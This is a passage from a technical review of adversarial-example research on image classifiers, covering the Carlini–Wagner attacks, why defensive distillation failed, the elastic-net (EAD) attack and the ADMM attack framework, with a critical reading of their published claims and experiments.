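The third test used Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. JSMA could not run on this network because it compares pairs of input values, and a single step would have required about 69 billion comparisons. The new L0 attack always succeeded. It changed 48 pixels on average for an untargeted attack and 410 for a random target, which is less than 0.5% of the image. Under L2, the new untargeted attack needed a distance of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool. Under L∞, the new attack, the iterative method and the one-step method all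 achieved an untargeted attack at 0.004. For random targets, the new attack always succeeded, at an average of 0.006. The iterative method needed 0.01, and the one-step method succeeded only 2% of the time.

Carlini and Wagner say they could give an ImageNet picture any chosen label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel value, which changes the value by one level out of 255, or 0.0039. Their averages support the claim for untargeted attacks, but the targeted attacks averaged 0.006, or about one and a half levels, so many of them must have needed a larger change.

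Finding these smaller changes took longer. The L0 attack was 2 to 10 times slower than an optimised JSMA, and the other two were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier methods. Still, no attack took more than a few minutes per image.

### How defensive distillation works

Distillation began as a way to train a small network to imitate a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept the two networks the same size and used the procedure as a defence. It relies on a softmax with a temperature T, which divides every logit by T before computing the probabilities. With two classes and logits of 10 and 0, the first class has a probability of 99.995% at T = 1 but only 52.5% at T = 100. The defence has four steps:

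1. Train a first network, the teacher, at a high temperature T.
2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities as "soft labels". The soft label for a badly written 7 might be 80% "7" and 20% "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the second network to use.

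The inventors expected the soft labels to discourage overconfidence during training and so produce a network whose output changes little when the input changes slightly. Their tests with JSMA seemed to confirm this. They tried to make the network misclassify each of 100 images as each of the nine other classes, changing at most 112 input values per attempt. On MNIST, the attack succeeded 95.89% of the time without distillation, 91% at T = 1, 24.67% at T = 5 and 0.45% at T = 100. On CIFAR-10, success fell from 87.89% without distillation to 5.11% at T = 100. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

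Limited numerical precision and a cap on the attack can explain two further measurements that looked like evidence of smoothness. At T = 100, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The experiments used 32-bit numbers, which lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸ and soon round to zero, so these gradients were barely distinguishable from zero. On MNIST, the average share of input values that JSMA changed rose from 1.55% to 14.08%. The attack stopped at a limit of 112 changed values, or 14.3% of an MNIST image, so the second figure probably reflects that limit more than the distance to an adversarial example.

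Papernot and colleagues warned that other attacks might still work. They also wrote that the defence "does not start an arms race", because they saw no clear way for an attacker to exploit knowledge of it. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) added a test with the fast gradient sign method. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, the attack's success rate fell from 88% to under 1.5% at a distillation temperature of T = 100.

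### Why the older attacks failed

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) traced the effect to the size of the logits. Training divides the logits by T, so the network learns to make them about T times larger. The sum of the absolute logits averaged 5.8 on an ordinary MNIST network and 482 on one distilled at T = 100.

Once the temperature returns to 1, the softmax no longer scales down these large logits. If one class's logit leads another's by 5 after division by 100 in training, it leads by 500 in use. The losing class then has a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, as does the gradient. Attacks that depend on the probabilities therefore have no direction to follow. This is an example of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the usual gradient no longer leads to them.

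Dividing all the logits by the same number never changes which is highest. An attacker can therefore restore the division by T to get usable gradients without changing the label the network gives any input. Carlini and Wagner made this change to JSMA, along with two smaller ones. Against a distilled MNIST network, the modified attack reached its target on 96.4% of images, changing 36.4 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% of images and changed 45 pixels on average, though Carlini and Wagner had tuned it for the distilled network.

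JSMA had failed for a different reason when it used the logits directly. It weighs a pixel's effect on the target class against its effect on all the other classes, including those with no chance of being predicted. If brightening a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, JSMA won't brighten it. Distillation makes the logits larger and so magnifies these irrelevant differences.

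The fast gradient sign method still did poorly on distilled networks after division by T, and Carlini and Wagner say they do not know why.

### The new attacks on distilled networks

The margin loss is computed from the logits, and its gradient doesn't vanish when they are large, so the three new attacks needed no special adjustment to work on distilled networks. The attacks succeeded on every image under every norm. The table compares the mean distances for random targets on ordinary networks and on networks distilled at T = 100.

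| Norm | MNIST ordinary | MNIST distilled | CIFAR ordinary | CIFAR distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation "added almost no value". This fits the L0 results and the L∞ results on MNIST. But on CIFAR-10, the L2 and L∞ distances rose by about 80%, which is more than "slightly worse", as they describe it. The changes to the images were still tiny in absolute terms, since an L∞ distance of 0.023 is about six levels out of 255.

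They also repeated the temperature experiment on MNIST, training networks with T from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell quickly as T rose, as the inventors had reported. The mean distance found by the L2 attack was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05). This is the strongest evidence in the paper that a higher temperature stopped JSMA without moving the adversarial examples farther away. This result does not explain the increase on CIFAR-10, where they did not report the same experiment.

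### The transfer test

A defence might block gradients so thoroughly that even the margin loss fails. To check for this, Carlini and Wagner propose making adversarial examples on an ordinary network and testing them on the defended one. They raise the confidence parameter κ to make the examples more likely to fool the defended network too. At κ = 20, the ordinary network assigns the target class at least 485 million times the probability of any other class.

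Carlini and Wagner first tested transfer between two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training data. The share of adversarial examples that transferred rose steadily with κ and reached nearly 100% at about κ = 20. When the second network was distilled, the share reached 100% only at κ = 40. Distillation made transfer harder but did not prevent it, and the attacker never needed a gradient from the defended network.

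In *EAD*, Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017) found a lower transfer rate in a similar test. Examples made with the Carlini and Wagner attack transferred to a distilled MNIST network at most about 88% of the time, also at κ = 40, while their own attack, which adds an L1 penalty, reached nearly 99%. The rate evidently depends on the networks and the set-up, but the rate in either test is high enough to defeat the defence. The test is less informative when transfer fails, because the defended network may have different adversarial examples.

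Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepted that both transfer and optimisation attacks could evade the original defence. Their revised version keeps the temperature at 1 and adds an extra class for suspicious inputs. In their MNIST tests, it handled most small perturbations, but an attack based on Carlini and Wagner's still succeeded when κ was between 2 and 2.5.

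### Three procedures and a missing norm

Each of the three attacks has its own procedure for its norm, so anyone who wanted another norm had to invent another procedure. The obvious missing norm was L1. Later in 2017, Carlini and colleagues used the method with L1 distance on small MNIST networks. On a network trained to resist attacks, a verifier completed 64 of 90 searches for closer adversarial examples and shortened the attack's distances by only about 6% on average, so the margin loss was suitable for L1 as well. The solver was a bigger obstacle. When Chen and colleagues added an L1 penalty to the L2 objective and kept the tanh substitution, changing the penalty's weight hardly affected the adversarial examples. The L1 norm has a kink at zero, where a pixel's change should stay if the pixel is not worth changing, and ordinary gradient steps tend to jump over that point.

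## How can one algorithm produce attacks under all four norms?

The L1 norm is not differentiable at zero, so the elastic-net attack (EAD) by Chen and colleagues leaves it out of the gradient step and handles it in a separate step. The 2018 ADMM framework does the same for all four norms.

### An L1 term in the objective

Let x₀ be the original image and x the changed one, so that δ = x − x₀. EAD solves:

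minimise c · f(x) + β‖x − x₀‖₁ + ‖x − x₀‖₂² such that x ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The loss f is the margin loss, and β sets the weight of the L1 norm. With β = 0, this is the objective of Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. The attack takes its name from the elastic net, the statistical term for a mixture of L1 and squared L2 penalties.

On the two-value classifier, if c is large enough, the best perturbation is (0.12 − 0.08β, 0.16 + 0.06β) for β from 0 to 1.5. This gives the L2 answer, (0.12, 0.16), at β = 0, then (0.08, 0.19) at β = 0.5 and the L1 answer, (0, 0.25), at β = 1.5. Increasing β further doesn't change the perturbation.

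Each iteration of the solver has two steps:

1. Take a gradient step of size α on everything except the L1 term.
2. Move every pixel's change towards zero by β. If the change was β or less, set it to exactly zero. Then clip the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1.

The second step is called shrinkage or soft thresholding. With β = 0.001, it turns a change of 0.0042 into 0.0032 and a change of −0.0007 into 0. EAD also carries momentum from one iteration to the next. At the end, it returns the successful image from all iterations whose change has the smallest elastic-net penalty or, alternatively, the smallest L1 norm.

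Compared with the Carlini and Wagner L2 attack, EAD with β = 0.001 and the L1 rule reduced the average L1 norm on MNIST from 22.5 to 14.1 but raised the L2 norm from 1.97 to 2.21. Both changes were larger on ImageNet, where the L1 norm fell from 232 to 41 and the L2 norm rose from 0.71 to 1.60.

As printed, the shrinkage step in Chen and colleagues' method subtracts β, but it should subtract αβ, where α is the step size. Once the search has settled at a pixel with a positive change, the gradient step must add exactly what shrinkage removes. The slope of the other terms must therefore have magnitude β/α, which is the condition for an L1 weight of β/α, not β. Since α starts at 0.01 and then decreases, the real weight is at least 100 times the stated one.

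If the experiments used the printed rule, EAD and the tanh substitution were solving different problems. The tanh version hardly responded to β on MNIST. At β = 0.01, the L1 term contributed only about 0.22 to its objective, against about 4 for the squared L2 length, so even a perfect solver could have lowered the objective only slightly by reducing that term. On CIFAR-10 the two terms were closer in size, and raising β from 0 to 0.01 lowered the average L1 norm from 13.6 to 11.5 with tanh and from 13.4 to 8.1 with EAD. Some of EAD's advantage probably comes from the heavier penalty, and the published numbers can't separate that from the effect of the shrinkage step.

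### Two copies of the image

EAD covers L1, L2 and mixtures of the two. In *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2018) set out to cover L0 and L∞ as well. They use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a technique from the 1970s that splits a problem into two easier ones and solves them in turn.

Zhao and colleagues give each of the attack's two demands, a small change and the target class, its own copy of the image and require the copies to agree:

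minimise D(x − x₀) + g(z) such that x = z and z ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The function g(z) is zero if no other class has a higher logit than the target, and infinite otherwise. This is still the original minimum-norm problem in different notation.

The next step replaces the constraint x = z with two extra terms. The result is called the augmented Lagrangian:

L(x, z, u) = D(x − x₀) + g(z) + uᵀ(x − z) + (ρ/2)‖x − z‖₂²

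The last term penalises any disagreement between the copies, with a positive weight ρ. The vector u has one entry per pixel value, and uᵀ(x − z) multiplies each entry by the disagreement at that pixel value and adds up the products. One can think of u as a list of prices that the algorithm adjusts until the copies agree. Writing u as ρs and completing the square gives a more convenient form:

L(x, z, s) = D(x − x₀) + g(z) + (ρ/2)‖x − z + s‖₂² − (ρ/2)‖s‖₂²

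Each round minimises this over x, then over z, and then corrects s. Terms that don't contain the variable in question drop out, which leaves three updates:

x ← the minimiser of D(x − x₀) + (ρ/2)‖x − z + s‖₂²

z ← the minimiser of g(z) + (ρ/2)‖x − z + s‖₂² over valid images

s ← s + x − z

The vector s is a running total of the difference between x and z. If x stays brighter than z at some pixel, s grows there, and the next round lowers x and raises z at that pixel. The loop stops when x and z are nearly equal and z barely changes from one round to the next.

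The distance D appears only in the x-update and the network only in the z-update, so changing the norm requires rewriting only the x-update.

### The update that contains the network

An infinite penalty has no useful gradient, so Zhao and colleagues replace g with c times the margin loss. They also keep the tanh substitution and use Adam to minimise:

c · f(z) + (ρ/2)‖z − (x + s)‖₂²

This objective differs from that of the Carlini and Wagner L2 attack only in its weights and in measuring distance from x + s instead of from the original image. The framework therefore runs an L2 attack in every round, and the chosen norm affects only the point from which the next round measures distance. Zhao and colleagues contrast their method with Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, which has to run the L2 attack repeatedly. Their method also runs an L2 attack repeatedly, but it uses the same loop for every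 norm.

The split also removes EAD's difficulty with tanh, because in ADMM the L1 norm and the tanh never appear in the same update. Soft thresholding is simple because the L1 norm applies directly to each pixel's change, and it would no longer be simple if that change were written in terms of tanh.

### The update that contains the norm

Let v = z − s − x₀. The x-update then looks for the δ that minimises:

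D(δ) + (ρ/2)‖δ − v‖₂²

This is a proximal step, which exactly solves the trade-off between keeping the perturbation small and keeping it near v. It needs no pass through the network, so it takes almost no compute.

For the **squared L2** norm, the derivative is 2δ + ρ(δ − v). Setting it to zero gives δ = ρ/(2 + ρ) · v, so every change shrinks by the same factor.

For the L1 norm, each entry can be solved separately. When δᵢ is positive, the objective has slope 1 + ρ(δᵢ − vᵢ), which is zero at δᵢ = vᵢ − 1/ρ. If vᵢ is positive but smaller than 1/ρ, the objective increases as δᵢ rises from zero, so the best δᵢ is zero. The same holds for negative vᵢ, with the signs reversed. This is soft thresholding at 1/ρ, which EAD also uses.

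Under the L0 norm, each entry has two sensible options. Leaving it at vᵢ adds 1 to the objective, because the entry counts as changed, and adds nothing to the second term. Setting it to zero adds (ρ/2)vᵢ². Any other value adds 1 plus a penalty for its distance from vᵢ, so it is worse than vᵢ itself. Zero is the better choice exactly when vᵢ² is below 2/ρ. Because the objective is a sum over entries, the best choice for each entry is also the best choice overall. Zhao and colleagues prove the same rule by counting zeros. For any given number of zeros, the objective is smallest when they are placed where v is smallest in magnitude, and each further zero lowers the objective as long as the next square is below 2/ρ.

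This step needs no gradient, but it counts a pixel's three colour values separately. To count whole pixels, as Carlini and Wagner do, one could compare the sum of the squares of the three values with 2/ρ.

**L∞.** The best δ caps every entry of v at some size r. Zhao and colleagues write that this problem has no closed-form solution and run Adam on it, which is cheap because the network isn't involved. But an exact solution is easy to compute. Lowering the cap by a tiny amount h reduces the norm by h, and it raises the second term by ρh times the total amount by which entries of v exceed the cap. The two effects balance when:

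Σᵢ max(|vᵢ| − r, 0) = 1/ρ

The left side falls as r rises, so one can find r by repeatedly halving an interval. If the absolute values of v sum to 1/ρ or less, the answer is δ = 0.

*ADMM Attack*, a 2019 version of the framework by Zhao, Xu and colleagues, uses this method, but its printed formula omits the absolute values and so caps only positive changes. For v = (0.12, −0.30, −0.02) and ρ = 40, the formula would reduce 0.12 to 0.095 and leave the largest change, −0.30, untouched. The correct result is (0.12, −0.275, −0.02).

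Another way to compute the L∞ step is to project v onto an L1 ball, which means finding the closest point to v whose entries have absolute values that sum to at most 1/ρ. Subtracting that point from v gives δ. The L1 step instead subtracts the projection of v onto an L∞ ball, which removes at most 1/ρ from each entry. The 2019 version also uses the plain L2 length in place of its square. That step subtracts a vector of length 1/ρ in the direction of v, or all of v if v is shorter than that.

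Suppose v = (0.12, 0.30, −0.02) and ρ = 40. The four steps give:

| Distance | Rule at ρ = 40 | Resulting δ |
|---|---|---|
| Squared L2 | multiply by 40/42 | (0.114, 0.286, −0.019) |
| L1 | shrink each entry by 0.025 | (0.095, 0.275, 0) |
| L0 | zero any entry whose square is below 0.05 | (0, 0.30, 0) |
| L∞ | cut 0.025 in total off the largest entries | (0.12, 0.275, −0.02) |

The L0 step removes the change of 0.12 because removing it adds a penalty of 20 × 0.0144 = 0.288, less than the penalty of 1 for keeping it. Removing the change of 0.30 would add a penalty of 1.8, so the step keeps that change at full size. The L∞ step reduces only the change of 0.30. It keeps even the tiny third change because removing it would not lower the norm.

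*ADMM Attack* extends the splitting by giving the validity constraint its own copy of the image. The update for that copy clips each pixel to the range 0 to 1, so the tanh substitution is no longer necessary. The distance, the loss and the validity constraint, three of the original attack's four replaceable parts, then each have their own update.

### A full run on the two-value classifier

To apply the universality test to the whole loop, suppose that c = 20, the target is class B, and every update is exact. If x + s falls short of the boundary, the z-update moves it to the nearest point on the boundary.

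The loop converges to (0.12, 0.16) for squared L2, (0, 0.25) for L1 and (1/7, 1/7) for L∞, which are the correct answers. The value of ρ changes the number of rounds needed but not the result. With squared L2 and ρ = 2, the loop reaches (0.12, 0.16) in the second round.

L0 is different. At ρ = 40, starting from the original input, the changes in each copy go like this:

| Round | v | Change in x | Change in z | s afterwards |
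|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.12, 0.16) | (−0.12, −0.16) |
| 2 | (0.24, 0.32) | (0.24, 0.32) | (0.12, 0.16) | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (0.12, 0.16) | (0, 0) | (0.12, 0.16) | (−0.12, −0.16) |

In round 2, both squares exceed 0.05 and both changes remain, but in round 3 the squares fall below 0.05 and the changes disappear. Round 1 ended the same way, so the loop repeats forever and never reaches a solution that changes only one value, even though one is enough.

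At ρ = 30, the threshold for the squares rises to 0.067. Only the second change is still nonzero after round 2, and by the fifth round both copies have settled at (0, 0.30), which is a correct answer under L0. At ρ = 100 the loop also ends with a single changed value, but at ρ = 200 it stops at (0.12, 0.16), where both values are changed. So the L0 attack works at 30, fails at 40, works at 100 and fails again at 200. A binary search over ρ could easily miss a value that works.

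### Choosing c and ρ

The x-update depends on ρ alone. The z-update depends only on the ratio c/ρ, because multiplying both numbers by the same factor doesn't move the minimum. Zhao and colleagues use a different policy for each norm:

| Attack | c | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | nine-step search, starting at 0.001 | 20 |
| L0 | 20 on MNIST, 200 on CIFAR-10 | nine-step search, starting at 3 on MNIST and 40 on CIFAR-10 |
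| L1 | 2 on MNIST, 40 on CIFAR-10, 200 on ImageNet | 10 on MNIST, 300 on CIFAR-10, 2,000 on ImageNet |
| L∞ | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For L2, they search in every round for the smallest c that brings the loss to zero, much as Carlini and Wagner do. The z-update then returns roughly the closest adversarial example to x + s, almost as it would with the infinite penalty. *Reinforced Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks Using ADMM*, by Zhao, Xu and colleagues from the same group, reports that changing ρ hardly affects the L2 results when c is chosen this way. The two-value classifier behaves the same way.

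For L0, ρ directly affects how large a change must be to be kept. At the starting values, this threshold is about 0.82 on MNIST and 0.22 on CIFAR-10. A smaller ρ raises the threshold and leads to fewer but larger changes. Zhao and colleagues found that a larger ρ made the attack succeed more often but changed more pixels, so they fix c and search over ρ instead.

For L1 and L∞, Zhao and colleagues found that fixed values worked well enough without a search. The L1 threshold, 1/ρ, is 0.1 on MNIST but 0.0005 on ImageNet, so a user with a new dataset would have to find new values. The right c also depends on the norm. On the two-value classifier, the smallest c that works is 0.08 for squared L2, 1/7 for L∞ and 1/4 for L1. Zhao and colleagues say that switching norms takes "little modifications", which is true of the algorithm's structure, but the user must also retune the weights and, for L0,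 search over a different weight.

The proximal step does more than ADMM to make the framework universal. One could replace the shrinkage in EAD with the L0 or L∞ proximal step and get another family of attacks, which would need one gradient of the network per step instead of a whole L2 attack per round. ADMM adds the freedom to use any solver for the z-update and any way of keeping the pixels valid.

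### Does the loop converge?

Zhao and colleagues claim on theoretical grounds that ADMM "introduces no additional sub-optimality" beyond that of ordinary gradient-based optimisation and has a faster linear convergence rate than earlier iterative attacks. A linear rate means the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per round.

The run at ρ = 40 contradicts the claim about sub-optimality. The loop missed the best answer even though every update was exact, so gradient descent cannot be the cause. Solving each half of a problem exactly does not guarantee a solution to the whole when one half is not convex. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. L0 is not convex because it jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as an entry changes.

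The claim about speed rests on a theorem from Hong and Luo (2012). *On the Linear Convergence of the Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers* proves a linear rate when every function in the objective is convex and the correction to the multipliers is sufficiently small, whereas the attack always adds the full difference between x and z. The margin loss of a linear classifier is convex for a targeted attack, so the two-value classifier meets the convexity condition for three of the four norms. The margin loss of a neural network is generally not convex, and when it is not convex, the theorem does not apply under any norm.

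The group's two later papers claim a "second-order" rate instead. This term usually describes methods that roughly double the number of correct digits each round, which is much faster than a linear rate. Both papers cite Hong and Luo, whose theorem doesn't establish such a rate even for convex problems.

A rate per round would be a poor measure of speed. One step of the iterative gradient sign method takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. One round of the ADMM L2 attack takes 9,000 of each, because it runs 1,000 steps of Adam for each of nine values of c.

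Theory for non-convex problems offers limited help. *Convergence Analysis of Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers* (2014) calls convergence on such problems "largely open", though it notes that many researchers had seen the method work extremely well on them. Later researchers proved convergence for several families of non-convex problems, but *Convergence for nonconvex ADMM, with applications to CT imaging* (Barber and Sidky, 2020) says these results generally assume that at least one of the two functions is smooth. The squared L2 length is smooth, so the L2 attack could conceivably have a guarantee if the other conditions hold. L0, L1 and L∞ are not smooth, and neither is the margin loss, which contains two maximum operations. Adam also solves the z-update only approximately, and even for convex problems, the standard guarantee holds only if such errors shrink quickly enough over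 the rounds.

An attack can still succeed without converging. The attacker can test both copies after every round and keep the smallest perturbation that works, as Carlini's code does after each step of Adam. Testing x, clipped to the valid range, is important under L0 because z usually differs slightly from the original at most pixels, so its perturbation has a large L0 norm even when that of x is small. At ρ = 30, this test would have found a one-value change in round 2, three rounds before the copies agreed. At ρ = 40 it would not have helped, since x only alternates between the original input and a change to both values. No available theorem rules out such failures on real networks, so experiments would have to show how common they are.

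## How strong were the ADMM attacks, and what do the published numbers support?

Zhao and colleagues called their ADMM attacks "so far the strongest", with a 100% success rate and the smallest perturbations under every norm. *ADMM Attack*, the 2019 version of the framework, reported a second set of experiments. In both papers, the ADMM attacks found smaller perturbations than the main rival attacks tested under every norm. However, the rivals probably had much less computing time, and the L∞ tests left out the most important rival.

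### The experiments

The set-up followed Carlini and Wagner's. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks had four convolutional layers and were 99.5% and 80% accurate, respectively, and the ImageNet network was Inception v3. For each of the L1, L2 and L∞ attacks, Zhao and colleagues took 1,000 correctly classified test images from each of the two smaller datasets and tried to turn every image into each of the nine wrong classes, for 9,000 attacks per dataset. For L0 they used 500 images. On ImageNet they used 100 images and nine random wrong classes for each, so the "worst case" there is the hardest of the nine classes tried rather than of all 999 wrong classes.

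The main comparisons were with Carlini and Wagner's attacks for L0 and L2, EAD for L1, and the iterative gradient method for L∞. The table gives the mean perturbation size for random targets. Every attack in it had a 100% success rate.

| Norm and dataset | Rival | Rival, 2018 | ADMM, 2018 | Rival, 2019 | ADMM, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 17.48 | 15.71 | 16.58 | 13.35 |
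| L0, CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 19.6 | 18.8 | 20.82 | 18.78 |
| L1, MNIST | EAD | 12.5 | 10.61 | 14.16 | 12.35 |
| L1, CIFAR-10 | EAD | 6.39 | 5.0 | 4.62 | 3.75 |
| L1, ImageNet | EAD | 165.5 | 92.7 | 112.7 | 75.2 |
| L2, MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 2.002 | 1.873 | 1.90 | 1.779 |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 0.347 | 0.337 | 0.322 | 0.315 |
| L2, ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner | 0.681 | 0.568 | 0.621 | 0.555 |
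| L∞, MNIST | iterative gradient | 0.233 | 0.178 | 0.234 | 0.191 |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | iterative gradient | 0.015 | 0.0114 | 0.0149 | 0.011 |
| L∞, ImageNet | iterative gradient | 0.0128 | 0.0059 | 0.010 | 0.0047 |

Some of the largest gains came with the hardest targets. In 2018, the ADMM L0 attack changed 25.87 pixels on MNIST in the worst case, compared with 31.48 for Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack. On ImageNet, the worst-case L1 norm was 142.1 for ADMM and 290 for EAD.

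The L0 result on CIFAR-10 is hard to interpret because Zhao and colleagues count changed colour values, while Carlini and Wagner count changed pixels. If each attack minimised its own version of L0, Carlini and Wagner's attack was minimising a different quantity from the one in the table. The two counts agree on MNIST because its images are greyscale.

### Success rates and averages

The claim of 100% success does not hold in one row of the 2018 results. For the hardest ImageNet targets under L2, ADMM succeeded on 97% of images, while Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on all of them. The mean distances, 0.701 for ADMM and 0.866 for Carlini and Wagner, cover only successful attacks, so ADMM's mean leaves out the three images on which it failed, which were probably difficult. This omission alone is unlikely to explain ADMM's smaller mean, because the three missing distances would have to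 average about 6.2 to raise it to 0.866. In the 2019 paper, ADMM succeeded on every image in this test and still had the smaller mean, 0.704 against 0.81.

Averaging distance over only the successful attacks is much more misleading when an attack usually fails. In 2018, the one-step gradient method under L1 had a mean distance of 229 on ImageNet for the easiest target and 67 for a random one. The random-target figure is lower, even though a random target can't be easier than the easiest, because it covers only the 1% of attacks that worked.

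Neither paper reports how much the distances varied between images. The Carlini and Wagner attack's average L2 distance fell by 5% on MNIST and 7% on CIFAR-10 between the 2018 and 2019 papers, under nominally the same set-up. In both years, ADMM's average distance was lower than Carlini and Wagner's by about 6% on MNIST and 2% to 3% on CIFAR-10. If each paper tested both attacks on the same images, the comparison is more precise than those shifts between papers suggest, but calculating how precise would require the differences for each image.

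At least one rival attack was probably tested on different images from ADMM. All 28 nonzero figures in the 2018 rows for the one-step L2 method match, to the last digit, the table that Chen and colleagues had published for EAD. Two random selections of images would not produce identical figures, so these almost certainly come from the same run. The tables also contain misprints. For the iterative L1 attack on CIFAR-10, the largest single change exceeds the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation in all three cases, which is impossible. A missing zero would explain it. These problems don't affect the comparison between ADMM and its strongest rivals, but they make small differences in the tables harder to trust.

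### How good were the rivals?

Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2018 that their attacks beat Carlini and Wagner's and EAD for each type of attack. Under L∞, however, they compared their attack only with the one-step gradient method and its iterative version, choosing the best budget for each from a fine grid. They ran the iterative version for just ten steps, and its average distortion on MNIST was 0.233. Carlini and Wagner had run it with smaller steps of 1/256 and got 0.19, so some of ADMM's lead came from a weak baseline.

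Carlini and Wagner's paper provides figures for a rough version of the missing comparison. Their L∞ attack had an average distortion (lower is better) of 0.16 on MNIST, 0.013 on CIFAR-10 and 0.006 on ImageNet. The 2018 ADMM attack was worse on MNIST, at 0.178, and slightly better on the other two, at 0.0114 and 0.0059. The images differed, as did the networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, so these results suggest only that the attacks were about equally strong.

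The L1 tests included EAD, but its ImageNet results were far worse than those published earlier. Chen and colleagues had also attacked Inception v3, using 100 images with nine targets each, and reported an average L1 norm of 40.9 and a worst case of 100. In the ADMM papers, EAD averaged 165.5 and then 112.7. ADMM's better result, 75.2, is still nearly twice the 40.9 already reported for EAD.

The choice of images can't easily explain this gap. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack gave similar averages in the two 2018-era set-ups, 0.705 for Chen and colleagues and 0.681 for Zhao and colleagues, so the images were about equally hard to attack. The largest single change averaged 0.293 in the original EAD experiments and 0.06 in the 2018 comparison. An attack that minimises L1 should make a few large changes, so the L1 penalty seems to have had much less effect in the rerun. The 2018 paper doesn't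 give the weight β that it used. Whatever the cause, the halving of the worst-case L1 norm on ImageNet, the paper's most striking result, is weak evidence of ADMM's strength.

On the smaller datasets, EAD ran normally but could have done better with tuning. The 2019 paper used β = 0.001 throughout, while the 2018 ADMM attack had c and ρ set separately for each dataset. When Chen and colleagues varied β, EAD's average L1 norm on MNIST fell from 14.11 at 0.001 to 11.59 at 0.05, which is lower than ADMM's 2019 result of 12.35 but higher than its 2018 result of 10.61. On CIFAR-10, β = 0.005 gave 5.15, close to the 2018 ADMM attack's 5.0. ADMM still led in some of these cross-paper comparisons, but by much less. The 2019 paper also overstates the worst-case L1 reduction on CIFAR-10 as about 33%, since its table gives 5.92 against 7.25, a reduction of 18%.

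### What the attacks cost

Zhao and colleagues report no running times, but the 2018 settings show how many steps of Adam each attack took on the network.

| Norm | Steps per ADMM attack | Steps for the rival |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 10 rounds × 9 values of c × 1,000 = 90,000 | 9,000 or up to 90,000 |
| L0 | 10 rounds × 9 values of ρ × 1,000 = 90,000 | varies by image |
| L1 | 80 rounds × 2,000 = 160,000 | probably 9,000 |
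| L∞ | 100 rounds × 2,000 = 200,000 | perhaps 10,000 |

The right-hand column is uncertain because Zhao and colleagues say only that they used the rivals' published code. By default, Carlini's L2 attack runs 10,000 steps for each of nine values of c, but his sample script, *test_attack.py*, sets 1,000, a tenth of the default (Carlini, 2016). His L0 code allows 1,000 steps per run and stops each run at its first success.

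Chen and colleagues ran both EAD and the L2 attack with nine values of c and 1,000 steps per value, and ran the iterative gradient method with 10,000 gradients per image. If Zhao and colleagues used the same settings, their L1 attack had about 18 times as many steps as EAD, and their L∞ attack had 20 times as many as the iterative method. EAD could have had even fewer steps, since its code documentation, *EAD Attack*, recommends a single value of c to save time.

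The L2 results are consistent with the smaller budget. Carlini and Wagner's attack had an average L2 distortion of 2.002 on MNIST in the 2018 comparison, close to the 1.972 that Chen and colleagues obtained with 9,000 steps. The images were different, so the similarity doesn't prove that the comparison used the smaller budget.

Extra steps could account for much of ADMM's lead on the two smaller datasets. Carlini and Wagner found that Adam usually came within 95% of the optimum in its first 1,000 steps, which leaves room for about the few percent by which ADMM won. Neither paper includes the obvious control of running Carlini and Wagner's attack from ten different starting points, which takes as much computation as ten rounds of the ADMM L2 attack. Carlini and Wagner's paper describes such restarts as a remedy for local minima, but their published code doesn't include them. ADMM's lead on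 ImageNet, 17% in 2018 and 11% in 2019, is the best evidence that splitting the problem helps in itself, though it also needs to be tested with equal computation.

### Tests on defended networks

In the 2018 paper, Zhao and colleagues also attacked defensively distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using 500 images and nine targets each. All four ADMM attacks and Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack succeeded every time at every temperature. They don't give the distances for these attacks, and success rates alone can't show which attack is stronger when each may make the perturbation as large as it needs. The test confirms that the margin loss still works inside ADMM, as expected, since the step of each ADMM round that involves the network is almost the same as Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack.

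The attacks differ more clearly in the transfer test. At κ = 50, the best setting, ADMM examples made on an ordinary MNIST network fooled a distilled one nearly 98% of the time for random targets. Above κ = 40, they transferred more often than Carlini and Wagner's. Beyond κ = 50, the rate fell because the attack began to fail even on the ordinary network.

In the last test, Zhao and colleagues made 9,000 adversarial examples from 1,000 MNIST training images, added them to the training set with the correct labels, and retrained the network. They did this once with Carlini and Wagner's attack and once with ADMM. A new ADMM attack still succeeded every time on both retrained networks, but it needed larger perturbations than before, and the largest on the network retrained with ADMM examples. Zhao and colleagues take this partly as a sign that ADMM is the stronger attack. With only one network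 for each attack, chance differences in training could also have contributed.

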